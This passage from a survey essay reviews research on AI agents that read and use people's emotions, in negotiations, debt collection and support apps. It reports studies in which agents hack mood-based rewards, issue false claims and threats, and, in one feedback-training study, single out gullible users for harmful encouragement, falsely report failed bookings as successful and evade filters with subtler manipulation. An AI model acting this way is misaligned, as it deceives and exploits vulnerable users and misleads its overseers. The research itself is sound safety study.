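Agents that ignored how people feel would avoid these problems but would be much worse at helping. Ding and colleagues give the example of an older person who misses a dose of medicine. The person may have forgotten, be confused, be having side effects, or have decided to stop. Another reminder suits only someone who forgot. In the support chat, an agent taking the words literally might answer "there is no point applying anywhere" with advice about job sites.

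People also read one another constantly, and few object. Street points out that speakers adapt explanations to what a listener seems to know, and that understanding how others feel is part of forming lasting relationships. Reading people also makes up for how badly they explain what they want. Someone who asks for help with a tax return may want an adviser, a finished form or a lesson in how tax returns work. It is also unclear whether a developer could stop an agent from modelling emotion, since language models register a user's emotion without being told to look for it. The developer mostly chooses what the agent stores and does.

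The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, though. An AI agent can apply one policy to every anxious customer at once, whereas a shop assistant reads one customer at a time, forgets most of them by the evening, and has a face the customer can read in return. In the pricing example, a gain of €4 per customer would come to €4 million over a million customers, though no single conversation would look unusual. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that effects on people's autonomy arise more in everyday interactions than through explicit manipulation, which makes them hard to regulate.

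Memory adds to the agent's advantage because the agent can learn which approach worked on this customer last time, while the customer learns little about the agent. Gabriel and colleagues expect people to overestimate such systems' knowledge and to treat them as neutral when they are not. Street adds that two users may get different answers to the same question because the system has assessed them differently, and neither can easily find out.

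These differences would matter less if the agent were on the user's side. A human therapist also remembers what patients say and knows far more about them than they know about the therapist. Patients accept this because the therapist has a duty to act for their benefit. Commercial interest is therefore the most serious of the four objections. A developer can delete the memory after each session, show users the estimate, or forbid the agent to use it in setting prices. Ding and colleagues would also require consent and restrict use of the model of the person to an agreed purpose. But such limits would often reduce the earnings of the company that has to adopt them.

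### When the relationship changes what the user wants

The pricing example takes customers' feelings as given, but an agent may be able to change them. Recognising that a customer is already anxious raises the shop's expected profit on that customer from €40 to €48, while making a calm customer anxious would raise it from €36 to €48. The shop therefore gains more by creating anxiety than by detecting it, and a countdown clock might serve both purposes.

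Over months, an agent may change what a person wants as well as how they feel. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want or ought to want from it. To do this, developers need some statement of the person's goals and some feedback on whether the system has met them, and they usually treat both as stable and independent of the system. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that a close relationship with an AI agent can change both. Someone who has grown attached to an agent may want different things from before and may judge its answers more kindly. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system with human goals while taking this mutual influence into account.

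They expect the influence to grow as agents remember more and do more for people. In human relationships, two people typically affect each other's lives, can't simply be replaced, and have past dealings that shape later ones. An agent with a long memory can give a user the impression of all three. Their argument largely doesn't depend on whether the agent feels anything, because perceiving a relationship is enough to change the user's behaviour.

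Suppose that in the spring, the person who writes to the support app would rather phone a sister, but she is asleep and the app is available. By the autumn, this user prefers the app and gives every conversation five stars. The app serves the user's autumn preferences very well, but by the spring preferences it has taken the sister's place. The ratings can't show which preferences are the right standard, because the app helped to produce the preference that it now satisfies.

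Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for cases where an agent uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions so that it scores well on something short-term, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. A support agent would do something similar if it made a user less able to cope alone and then earned high ratings for comforting them.

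This can happen without anyone intending it, which is why Kirk and colleagues find it especially worrying. It fits awkwardly with a definition of manipulation as hidden influence, since there may be no one hiding anything. It fits Klenk's definition better, because the score, rather than any concern with the user's reasons, explains the agent's behaviour. Some companies may also welcome the result. Kirk and colleagues quote the chief executive of Replika, a companion app, asking "how can you not fall in love with" something that is always there and never criticises you.

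An agent that models a user's emotional state may create three conflicts within that person. The user's present and future selves may want different things. For example, the user may not welcome a suggestion tonight to send off a job application, even though doing so would help them next month. The user's own judgement may also become hard to separate from the agent's influence, since people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. Finally, time with the agent may compete with time with other people. Loneliness often comes before a strong attachment to an AI, so the users most at risk of withdrawing further may be those who already have the least company.

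Changing what someone wants is not always harmful. Friends and therapists do it too, and a good therapist does it deliberately. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate change is difficult to distinguish from undue influence. They suggest helping users notice patterns in their relationship with the AI that they would reject on reflection. That is a better standard than a star rating, but by the time users reflect, months of conversation have already influenced them.

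The app could instead ask on the first evening what the user hopes for, and keep to the answer later. If the user had said that they wanted to talk to their sister more, the app could bring this up in the autumn, even if that lowered its ratings. Gabriel and colleagues also allow that an assistant may use some forms of advance commitment to help people reach long-term goals. But this approach may give too much weight to what the user wanted earlier, because the user may have learned something about the sister since the spring.

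The argument about changing preferences also goes beyond the available evidence. Kirk and colleagues note that much of what researchers know about how people respond to computers comes from single-session experiments, which are too short to show a person's preferences shifting over months.

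## Simulated negotiations between AI agents

Unlike the single-session experiments, most tests of emotional bargaining agents involve no people. One language model plays the buyer or the creditor, a second plays the other side, and often a third judges how well they did. Researchers can run thousands of these negotiations and train an agent on the results without putting a real debtor under pressure. It is less clear how much they can learn this way about an agent negotiating with a real customer who has rent due.

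### Training an agent on guesses that work

Hwang and colleagues tested their training method on Sotopia, a collection of role-play scenarios in which two characters have private goals. In one, the characters haggle over a used BMW, and in another, two roommates disagree about noise. To make the training data, the researchers cut off 500 of these conversations after at most four turns, before either character had got what they wanted. The model then wrote guesses and replies to continue each conversation, and the researchers kept those that led to high average goal scores. They usually required an average of at least 9 out of 10, so neither character could score below 8.

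The model learned two tasks from these examples, which were to write the guess from the scene and to write the reply from the scene and the guess. The researchers then tested it on Sotopia's hard set, 14 scenarios that had been difficult for GPT-4, with five pairs of characters in each. The same model played both characters, and GPT-5-mini scored how far they achieved their goals:

| Model | Untrained | Prompted to write guesses first | Trained |
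|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.96 | 5.27 | 5.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.26 | 5.86 | 6.32 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.22 | 4.80 | 5.68 |

The guesses themselves seem to matter, because when the researchers trained the models on the replies alone, the goal scores were 5.23, 5.70 and 4.85, well below those in the last column. The characters also got on better after training. On a scale from −5 to 5 for the effect on their relationship, Llama's score rose from −1.59 to 1.27.

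In one example, a playwright wants to sell a play to a friend who runs a production company and has little money this season. As the playwright, the untrained model asks for $50,000, is offered $40,000, suggests $45,000, and gets no further. The trained model works out that the friend likes the play but can't afford a full production, and proposes a few community performances first.

That guess is about money and intentions more than feelings, which is typical. After training, the models wrote more guesses about intentions and fewer about emotions. They also relied less on building rapport and more often compromised or offered a solution. So an agent that keeps whichever guesses lead to good results may pay less attention to how the other side feels, at least in scenarios like these.

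The scores in the table average both characters, so they don't show whether a trained agent does better for itself. Hwang and colleagues also paired one trained agent with an untrained partner and compared it with an agent that had only the prompt. These are that agent's own goal scores, with the size of each model in billions of parameters (B):

| Untrained partner | 3B agent, prompted | 3B agent, trained | 7B agent, prompted | 7B agent, trained |
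|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 3.85 | 4.01 | 3.84 | 4.39 |
| 7B | 4.35 | 3.95 | 4.35 | 4.34 |
| 14B | 3.58 | 3.64 | 4.12 | 4.27 |
| 32B | 3.63 | 3.48 | 3.77 | 4.14 |

Training helped the larger agent against three of the four partners. It did little for the smaller one, whose score fell by 0.40 points against the 7B partner. Several of the differences are close to 0.13 points, which is how much goal scores typically varied between repeated runs. But the average of the two sides' scores rose in seven of the eight pairings. When the smaller agent faced the 32B partner, its own score fell while the average rose from 5.28 to 5.40, so the partner's score must have risen.

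This result is unsurprising because the procedure selects for both parties' success, and so produces an agent that is good at finding agreements. The result is weak evidence that modelling someone's state of mind gives an agent an advantage over them.

In their ethics statement, Hwang and colleagues say that the same ability could help in tutoring, counselling and customer service, or be used to manipulate people in political persuasion and scams. They recommend that applications avoid human names and avatars and clearly identify themselves as AI. The customer with the torn sofa would then know that the agent isn't a person, but still wouldn't know what it is trying to achieve.

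### When knowing more doesn't help

An agent could fail to profit because it has misread the other side. To remove that possibility, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave one or both agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities in some runs. A buyer agent and a seller agent negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery time, warranty and colour. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement with a large Qwen3 model, and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

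The agents understood the lists and referred to them early in their written reasoning, but the informed side did not reliably benefit. When only the seller knew the buyer's preferences, the buyer got a better deal and the seller a worse one. The agents tended to give the other side what it wanted without asking for enough in return. For example, a seller that learned the buyer needed the car soon might promise early delivery without raising the price. Requiring agents to state before each offer what they would give and what they wanted in return didn't make the final deals more efficient. The final price depended much more on the first price named than on what the agents valued.

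An untrained shop agent might behave in the same way and respond to the customer's worry about rent by offering the €200 in cash. That would be good for the customer, but it is a weak safeguard, because developers can train an agent to profit from what it infers. The small model that Hua and colleagues trained for negotiation got better deals, although prompting alone had made its results worse.

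### Agents that choose which emotion to display

Other researchers optimise the emotion that an agent shows. The buyer in *EvoEmo* has a table with one row and one column for each of seven emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. Each row gives the chance of each emotion coming next, given the current one. An angry buyer, for example, might have a 60% chance of staying angry, a 30% chance of turning sad and a 10% chance of becoming neutral. The program draws the next emotion at random with those chances and adds an instruction such as "You feel angry" to the buyer's prompt. The draw depends on the buyer's own last emotion, so the method doesn't need to estimate how the seller feels.

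To find a good table, the program starts with a varied population of them and has each one negotiate. Tables that do well are more likely to become parents of the next generation, which combines their emotion sequences and adds random changes. The score for a successful negotiation is proportional to:

*b* / (1 + log *e*)

Here *b* is the share of the seller's possible profit that the buyer has bargained away, and *e* is the number of rounds. A failed negotiation scores 0. Suppose a seller asks €500 for a bicycle that cost €300. If the buyer gets it for €400 after two rounds, *b* is 0.5 and the score is about 0.30, using natural logarithms. If the buyer gets it for €340 after ten rounds, *b* is 0.8 but the score is only 0.24. A buyer can therefore score higher by settling quickly, even at a higher price.

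The researchers used 20 sales scenarios taken from Craigslist listings, with GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 as buyers and sellers. After one generation, buyers saved an average of 11.4% of the asking price. After five, they saved 41.7%, and negotiations had shortened from 9.5 rounds to 6.0. Five more generations brought no further savings. In all nine pairings of models, the evolved buyers saved more than buyers with a fixed emotion or no assigned emotion.

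These figures probably overstate how well the method would work elsewhere, because the researchers tested each strategy on the same opponents it had evolved against. The opponents also responded differently to emotions. GPT-5-mini sellers conceded more to anger and disgust, DeepSeek sellers conceded more to sadness and fear, and Gemini sellers barely responded to any fixed emotion. A strategy that exploits these differences may be adapted to one company's model rather than to bargaining in general.

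Some of the sellers pressured buyers by threatening to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and by making false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it. The paper attributes this behaviour to *EvoEmo*'s optimisation, but its experiments optimised only the buyers, so this may simply be how ordinary models bargain when told to sell something.

EmoMAS, Long and colleagues' debt-collection system, estimates the other side's emotion before choosing its own. The first of its three components looks up the best reply in a table of payoffs, where two joyful parties get 4 points each and two angry ones get 1 each. The researchers chose these values to fit a theory of social exchange rather than measuring them. The second component learns from the results of earlier moves, and the third uses a language model to assess which emotion would be psychologically plausible.

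With GPT-4o-mini on both sides of the debt negotiations, EmoMAS reached an agreement every time, compared with 90% for the plain model. Its outcome score was 14.8, against 14.5, and the 95% confidence intervals (10.0 to 21.2 and 9.7 to 20.1) overlap almost completely. In negotiations about a student's bedtime, the gap was wider (75.6 against 57.3), but the intervals still overlap. The system may help agents reach agreements, but it shows little sign of getting a better deal from debtors.

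Long and colleagues also had GPT-5 look for deceptive or coercive tactics in simulated talks between a rescue robot and injured disaster survivors who were putting pressure on it. These are the manipulation rates it assigned when GPT-4o-mini played the robot:

| System choosing the robot's emotion | Manipulation rate |
|---|---|
| Psychological plausibility only | 42.4% |
| Full EmoMAS | 51.4% |
| Learning from results only | 56.3% |
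| Payoff table only | 61.5% |

Systems that chose emotions to improve their payoff manipulated more than the one that chose plausible emotions, so the objective again seems to matter. The researchers did not report a manipulation rate for the plain model, so it is unclear how much of the manipulation came from managing emotions at all.

The largest improvement comes from later work on debt negotiations by some of the same researchers. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmoDistill*, collected 8,000 negotiations in each of four settings, with a large model displaying randomly chosen emotions from a list of 28. One part of their agent learned from these records which emotion to display at each point. Another part, a small language model, learned how to express it in an effective message. They scored each debt negotiation by how much the agent gained, with 0 for a failure and averages given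 as percentages:

| Agent | Agreements | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, no emotion chosen | 50% | 5.0 |
| Small model, untrained | 25% | 8.8 |
| Random emotions | 85% | 40.6 |
| Small model, trained on good examples without emotions | 90% | 55.0 |
| Large model, learned choice of emotion | 95% | 63.6 |
| Small model, trained on good examples with emotions | 100% | 69.8 |
| Full system | 90% | 72.2 |

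Most of the rise from 5.0 to 72.2 has explanations other than emotional strategy. Choosing emotions at random raised the score to 40.6, perhaps because almost any emotional instruction makes a polite model less likely to concede. Training the small model on good examples without emotions raised its score from 8.8 to 55.0. Including emotions in that training added 15 points. This gain is a better measure of the emotions' value than the full rise, but it comes from only 20 test scenarios.

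The advantage was also inconsistent. In the disaster setting, the full system scored 30.0, below the untrained small model's 37.9. In debt negotiations, it scored 68.9 against both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 but only 13.3 against a small Qwen model. A weaker opponent would not be expected to lower its score, so its performance probably depends on how particular models respond to its messages.

*EmoDistill* says the technique could make a user's own agent less vulnerable to emotional pressure, and warns against using it to manipulate people. The paper also says its results are not evidence about negotiation with humans.

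### Angry and happy buyers

Luca and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They had five models haggle over 350 products, with six possible emotions for the buyer and six for the seller, including neutral. Some results by the buyer's emotion were:

| Buyer | Deals reached | Average discount in those deals | Seller's average price cut per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.4% | 0.0% | 12.7% |
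| Sad | 6.4% | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Happy | 28.9% | 10.1% | 4.5% |

Sellers cut their prices fastest for angry buyers, but these buyers almost never bought anything, and the few who did paid essentially full price. Happy buyers reached the most deals with the smallest concessions per round. Fearful buyers got the largest discounts, 17.4%, but reached a deal only 3.5% of the time.

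All the deal rates are low partly because half the negotiations had no price that both agents were allowed to accept. In those runs, the researchers set the buyer's budget at 80% of the seller's cost to see whether the agents would respect their limits. Rejecting the seller's price was therefore often the right decision, and if every agent had obeyed its instructions, the deal rate could not have exceeded 50% with any emotion.

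Anger also changed the buyer's decisions, not only its tone. Only the buyer could accept or reject an offer, and angry buyers walked away from 87% of negotiations. A person who loses their temper may also walk away, but these walkouts make it hard to tell how sellers respond to anger itself. A cleaner experiment would fix the buyer's offers and the price it would accept, and vary only the emotion in its messages.

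The concession figures also need careful interpretation. The slope is the total price cut divided by the number of rounds, and negotiations with angry buyers lasted about 6 turns, compared with nearly 14 for happy ones. A seller who cut the price by the same total amount in both would appear to concede more than twice as fast to the angry buyer. The products also range from a $6 grocery item to a $12.5 million property. The published figures match dollar concessions divided by an average price of about $1.5 million, so a few very expensive properties probably dominate them.

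In all five models, angry buyers reached almost no deals and happy buyers reached the most, but the size of the effect varied. Happiness raised the deal rate from 7.7% for neutral buyers to 34.5% with DeepSeek-R1, but only from 22.8% to 28.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sad buyers reached a deal 12.2% of the time with Gemini and 1.2% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Much stronger models have since replaced all five, and these differences suggest that the newer models' numbers could differ too.

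The results for anger also conflict with those in *EvoEmo*, although in both studies a language model was told to act angry while buying something. In *EvoEmo*, buyers who stayed angry often got better prices than buyers with no assigned emotion, though negative emotions made a breakdown more likely. In the other study, anger ended nearly every negotiation. The studies used different models, instructions and buyer budgets, so anger in a simulation may have no stable effect that could carry over to people.

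### How closely simulated bargaining resembles the real thing

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison with people. It used 248 text conversations in which two people acted out a dispute much like the one about the sofa. A customer had bought a sports jersey online for a sick nephew and wanted a refund, while the seller wanted the customer to remove a bad review. Four language models then played out the same dispute 250 times each, with a mix of personalities and priorities that matched the human players'.

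All four models expressed more anger than people did. The human average was 0.286. GPT-4.1, the closest model, scored about 0.18 higher, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 0.37 higher. The models' anger also varied less between conversations. Someone walked away in 53% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's disputes but in almost none of Claude's. A developer who tested a refund agent against both models would get opposite impressions of how far customers can be pushed. The human benchmark was also role-play, so its participants hadn't lost any money.

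*Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) found, like earlier research, that anger was associated with escalation in disputes between people. It also found that other expressions, such as compassion, were important.

Models bargain differently from people even when nobody assigns them an emotion. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which groups of people and groups of models gained about the same overall. The models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people made tougher offers that others rejected more often. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human buyers and sellers opened near the middle of the range of possible deals and settled there, at $230,000. Every model playing a buyer opened at the seller's minimum of $225,000, and some models playing sellers revealed their minimum price against instructions. Earlier research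 cited in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) found that people can exploit models just by persisting. A pressure tactic that works on a compliant model may therefore fail on a customer who is used to arguing with shops.

Asking models to think about the other side's state of mind doesn't clearly solve this problem. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had six models play 2,700 bargaining games in which one agent proposed how to split $10 and the other accepted or refused. Each agent was told to be greedy, fair or selfless, and some had to reason about their own or the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions before acting. The researchers report that this reasoning brought the agents closer to human norms, but most of the differences between reasoning methods were no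 longer robust when they allowed for similarities between games played under the same conditions. They also took the norms from earlier literature, such as a 50% share for a fair player, instead of observing people in the same game. Greedy and selfless agents were less extreme than those norms, possibly because developers train models to behave in ways people approve of. A simulated debtor meant to be stubborn may therefore give in sooner than a stubborn person would.

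Using a model as the judge adds another source of error. Hwang and colleagues handled this comparatively well. They repeated their scoring with four judges and found the same broad pattern, although the judges' ratings correlated only at about 0.6 to 0.7. They also asked three people to check a sample of 25 judgments, and a majority accepted the judge's reasoning about goals in 84% of them.

In the *EmoDistill* experiments, one model both played the opponent and labelled the training messages. When the researchers used a different model as the labeller, it agreed with the original model's preferences only 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The newly trained agent still scored 63.5, which supports the result but doesn't show that the labels are reliable. In the study by Luca and colleagues, the judge and human readers agreed on whether a buyer had accepted, rejected or continued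 in 72% to 86% of cases. Errors of that size matter when most of the deal rates are below 20%.

A simulated user also has nothing at stake. The model playing a debtor can write that it is frightened, but it has no rent to pay and cannot resent the creditor next month. In van Kleef's terms, it can draw inferences from a display of anger, but these experiments don't show that it reacts emotionally, and much of what people do in a dispute comes from such reactions. The scores usually cover only the deal. If the shop's agent settles for €150, a simulation records €50 saved, but not whether the customer feels tricked, tells friends or never buys there again. It also can't measure whether the customer minds having their emotions read.

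Simulations are better at showing what an agent will learn to do when its developers reward it for a result. If a creditor's agent learns to use threats and false deadlines while bargaining with a model, its developers have good reason to expect it to try them on people, even if they can't predict how often these tactics will succeed. Simulations also make it easy to compare objectives, as in the manipulation rates for the rescue robot.

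Sometimes the other party is a language model. If a customer sends an agent to negotiate a refund with a shop, testing against that agent gives direct evidence of how it responds to anger or a deadline, at least until its developer updates it. If the agent gives in too easily, the customer can lose €50 even if the shop never learns how the customer feels.

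## Simulated support conversations and training on the user's mood

Developers who train a support agent on simulated users have to decide what counts as success, because a support conversation usually has no outcome as definite as the price reached in a simulated negotiation. The most direct measure is the user's mood.

### Mood as the reward

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained an agent this way at the Chinese company Tencent. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays a user with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the agent, the model estimates how the reply would make the user feel, updates a mood score between 0 and 100, and writes a message that fits the new score. The conversation stops when the agent has met the user's emotional goal, when the score falls to 0, or after ten turns. The agent's reward is the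 final score divided by 100. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the agent to do more of what earned high rewards.

The researchers call this reward "verifiable" because the simulator gives reasons for each change in the score. They also cite earlier work in which the score agreed with an established questionnaire about relationships. But the reward doesn't measure any real person's mood.

They started from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and used 500 scenarios about problems such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. In one version, the agent had to write down its thoughts about the user before each reply. These are some of the results, where a success is a conversation that reached the top of the scale and a failure is one that ended below 10:

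| Agent | Average final score | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| Small model, trained to reply directly | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
| Small model, trained to think first | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without this training | 82.4 | 55% | 4% |

The best trained agent lost little of its ability in mathematics (77.8 before, 76.6 after), but its style moved from about −4.5 to about +4 on a scale from −5 (offering solutions) to +5 (offering empathy). It praised users and restated their problems more, while advice remained rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as genuine empathy replacing shallow problem-solving. The agent may also have learned what DeepSeek-V3 responds well to, since that model played the users in both training and testing. Early in training, a piece of advice lowered the user's score by about 4 points on average, but by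 the end it raised the score. This supports Wang and colleagues' interpretation, because the agent seems to have learned when advice is welcome.

The instructions also made closeness a goal in itself, because they told the agent to improve a friend's mood "or to make your relationship with them closer". An agent with that goal could count a user's growing attachment as progress.

Training on more guarded simulated users produced a worse agent. The researchers built a second simulator whose users revealed less and accepted the agent's approach 33% of the time instead of 52%. An agent trained on these users scored 66.4 on the ordinary test. Even on a test with guarded users, it scored lower than the agent trained on more open users (44.7 against 59.6). Developers therefore have a practical reason to train on simulated users who are easier to please than many real people.

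*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improves on these scores by changing the reward criteria from turn to turn as a person's needs change. The paper warns that such a reward can make an agent more persuasive as well as more supportive, and recommends monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance.

### A reassuring reply and an honest one

The following example uses invented scores. Some weeks before the 1:40 a.m. conversation, the support app's user mentions three unopened letters from the bank and asks whether they can wait until life feels less bleak. A reassuring agent replies that the letters can wait and that rest matters more. An honest agent sympathises, but adds that one letter may have a deadline and suggests opening it now.

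| | Reassuring reply | Honest reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mood before the reply | 30 | 30 |
| Mood just after it | 60 | 20 |
| Mood at the end of the conversation | 70 | 50 |
| Reward | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Mood a week later | 15 | 55 |

In the first case, the user misses the deadline for requesting lower loan payments and owes a late fee. In the second, the bank has agreed to lower the payments. Training compares the two rewards with their average, 0.60, and makes the reassuring reply more likely. The late fee can't affect this update, because the agent received its reward when the conversation ended.

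If the reward were the average of the user's mood at the end of the conversation and a week later, the honest reply would score higher, 52.5 to 42.5. But the developer would have to wait a week to ask a real user, or have a language model make up what happened in that week.

The rule that ends a conversation at 0 adds to the problem by making honesty riskiest for the agent when the user is most distressed. If the user had started at 10 instead of 30, the same honest reply would have ended the conversation with no reward, before the agent could help with the letter.

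Training on a simulated user's mood doesn't always favour reassurance, because a user who wanted practical help might prefer the honest reply. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for people's well-being, argues that pressure towards reassurance is still predictable. When a reward favours affirmation, models learn to confuse supporting a person with endorsing their beliefs, because endorsement scores well in the short term.

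### Rewarding values instead

Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, looked for a reward that polite thanks alone wouldn't raise. A program that rates how positive a message is gave a perfunctory "Thank you" 0.758, but only 0.583 to a message in which someone committed to change while admitting that it wouldn't be easy.

They therefore rewarded the agent when the person seeking help expressed any of 20 kinds of value, such as self-direction or benevolence. To check that this was a reasonable target, they first looked at an existing collection of support conversations between people. Seekers whose distress fell most expressed an average of 7.9 positive values in their last four messages, compared with 6.5 for those whose distress fell less.

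One model, trained on posts and comments from a Reddit support forum, picks the values to encourage next. A second drafts a reply that might encourage them, and the agent decides whether to use the draft. The reward for a reply is:

*R* = *N*₁ + *γN*₂ + *γ*²*N*₃

*N*₁, *N*₂ and *N*₃ are the number of times the chosen values appear in each of the seeker's next three messages, and *γ* sets how much later messages count. The best version used *γ* = 1, which weights all three equally. For example, if a reply is meant to encourage self-direction, and the seeker expresses it once in the next message, not at all in the second and twice in the third, the reward is 3. The researchers then trained the agent to prefer the better of two possible replies.

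They also trained a version by rewarding positive emotion. Across conversations with 120 simulated seekers, those who talked to the value-based agent ended with slightly less negative emotion (1.75 against 1.86 on a five-point scale), and the agent scored slightly higher on overall skills (4.87 against 4.82). When GPT-4o-mini judged which agent did more to reinforce values, the two were almost exactly tied. Rewarding values instead of positive emotion therefore did little harm to seekers' mood, but it also made little difference to the agent's results.

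Two clinical psychologists among the researchers praised the agent for acknowledging people's difficulties and drawing attention to their strengths. Nobody tested whether the benefits lasted. In the bank-letter example, the agent might be rewarded because the user writes "I want to be in control of my life again", even if the user still doesn't open the letters.

### Learning which users to exploit

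An agent trained on approval can also learn to treat some users differently from others. In an early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the therapy setting, users described temptations such as returning to drugs. Some gave a good rating when the agent encouraged them to give in, while the rest preferred sound advice. The users' background descriptions included clues to which kind they were, such as that they were easily convinced or made their own decisions.

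When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice, even when no one was described as gullible. An agent that encouraged everybody would lose the approval of the other 98%, so harmful encouragement increases overall approval only if the agent can recognise who wants it. The shop in the pricing example similarly gained from recognising anxious customers.

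Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If an agent behaves badly in 2% of conversations, a reviewer who reads 50 random transcripts has about a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Standard tests didn't detect it either. After training with 2% of such users, the model scored no worse than before on tests of toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth).

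Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a travel-booking task, the model had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When trained with the filter, it stopped lying about the bookings but began talking users out of their trips.

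The researchers also asked the therapy model to reason in writing before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being. A developer who reads an agent's notes about a user's emotional state may therefore find expressions of concern even when the agent's reply harms the user.

The researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the study can't measure how common such people are. They also used older models and conversations of only one or two turns. But a small minority of such users is enough to produce the result, and a popular support app would probably have some.

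*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduces this kind of targeting in newer training for empathetic dialogue. It also examines the more common case, in which the agent can't tell which users want validation. In theory, training then optimises for an average over types of user, so people who would rather hear that they were wrong may get some of the validation that others reward.

### Warmth and accuracy

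Training a model to sound caring can affect what it tells users, even without rewards from them. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Some versions of the questions added a feeling, a wrong belief or both, so a user might say they feel down and think the Earth is flat.

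Compared with the original models, the warm ones made this many more errors, in percentage points:

| What the question included | Additional errors |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from several analyses, so small differences between rows mean little. Among sadness, anger and happiness, however, only sadness made a clear difference. A sad user of a warm support agent would therefore be especially likely to get a wrong answer about medication.

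To check whether any retraining would have the same effect, the researchers rewrote the same replies in a cold, direct style and trained three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as before on general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had weaker and less consistent effects.

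Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the main cause. They rebuilt the training set at about ten times the size and also trained models on the original replies with no change of tone, a comparison the earlier work lacked. This often hurt performance as much as warm training did. On questions about common misconceptions, for example, Llama's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% with either kind of training. They conclude that much of the loss comes from training on conversations unlike the test questions.

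Their other results are less favourable to warmth. They trained three models on a smaller set of examples that resembled the tests, using either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to each topic. The honesty test measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure:

| Model | Honesty before training | Warm throughout | Tone suited to topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
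| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

With the larger set, however, all three models were more honest after warm training than after training with no change of tone. The effect of warmth therefore seems to depend on the training data. Shi and colleagues also trained only small models, while the cold-training comparison used larger ones. The "can reduce" in the published title fits the combined evidence better than the more categorical title of the 2025 preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

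In a preliminary experiment closer to training on mood, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward empathy in a version of Qwen2.5-7B, the model the Tencent researchers had used. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty declined. This was a single run, but it matters because the Tencent researchers' tests of their agent's mathematics, coding and ability to follow instructions would not reveal a loss of honesty.

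Emotional wording can also cause a different error. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to medical questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, even though it hadn't been trained to be warm. It sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. The same kinds of remarks made all the models they tested more honest, so a user's emotion doesn't always make a model more likely to agree.

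### Putting dependence into the objective

If rewarding mood or warmth has these side effects, a developer could penalise them directly. Manir and Oates (2026) aim for "support without dependency" in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*. Their agent works from a record of the user's goals, boundaries, preferences, vulnerability, commitments and sources of stress. In their example, a student wants to finish some coursework without burning out, has ruled out all-nighters, and has a vulnerability score of 0.72 out of 1. The student then writes that staying up all night may be the only way to catch up.

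A small network estimates the user's vulnerability as a number *m* between 0 and 1, called the care signal. The agent uses it to set the temperature, which controls how varied a language model's wording is, for one possible reply:

temperature = 0.90 − 0.40*m*

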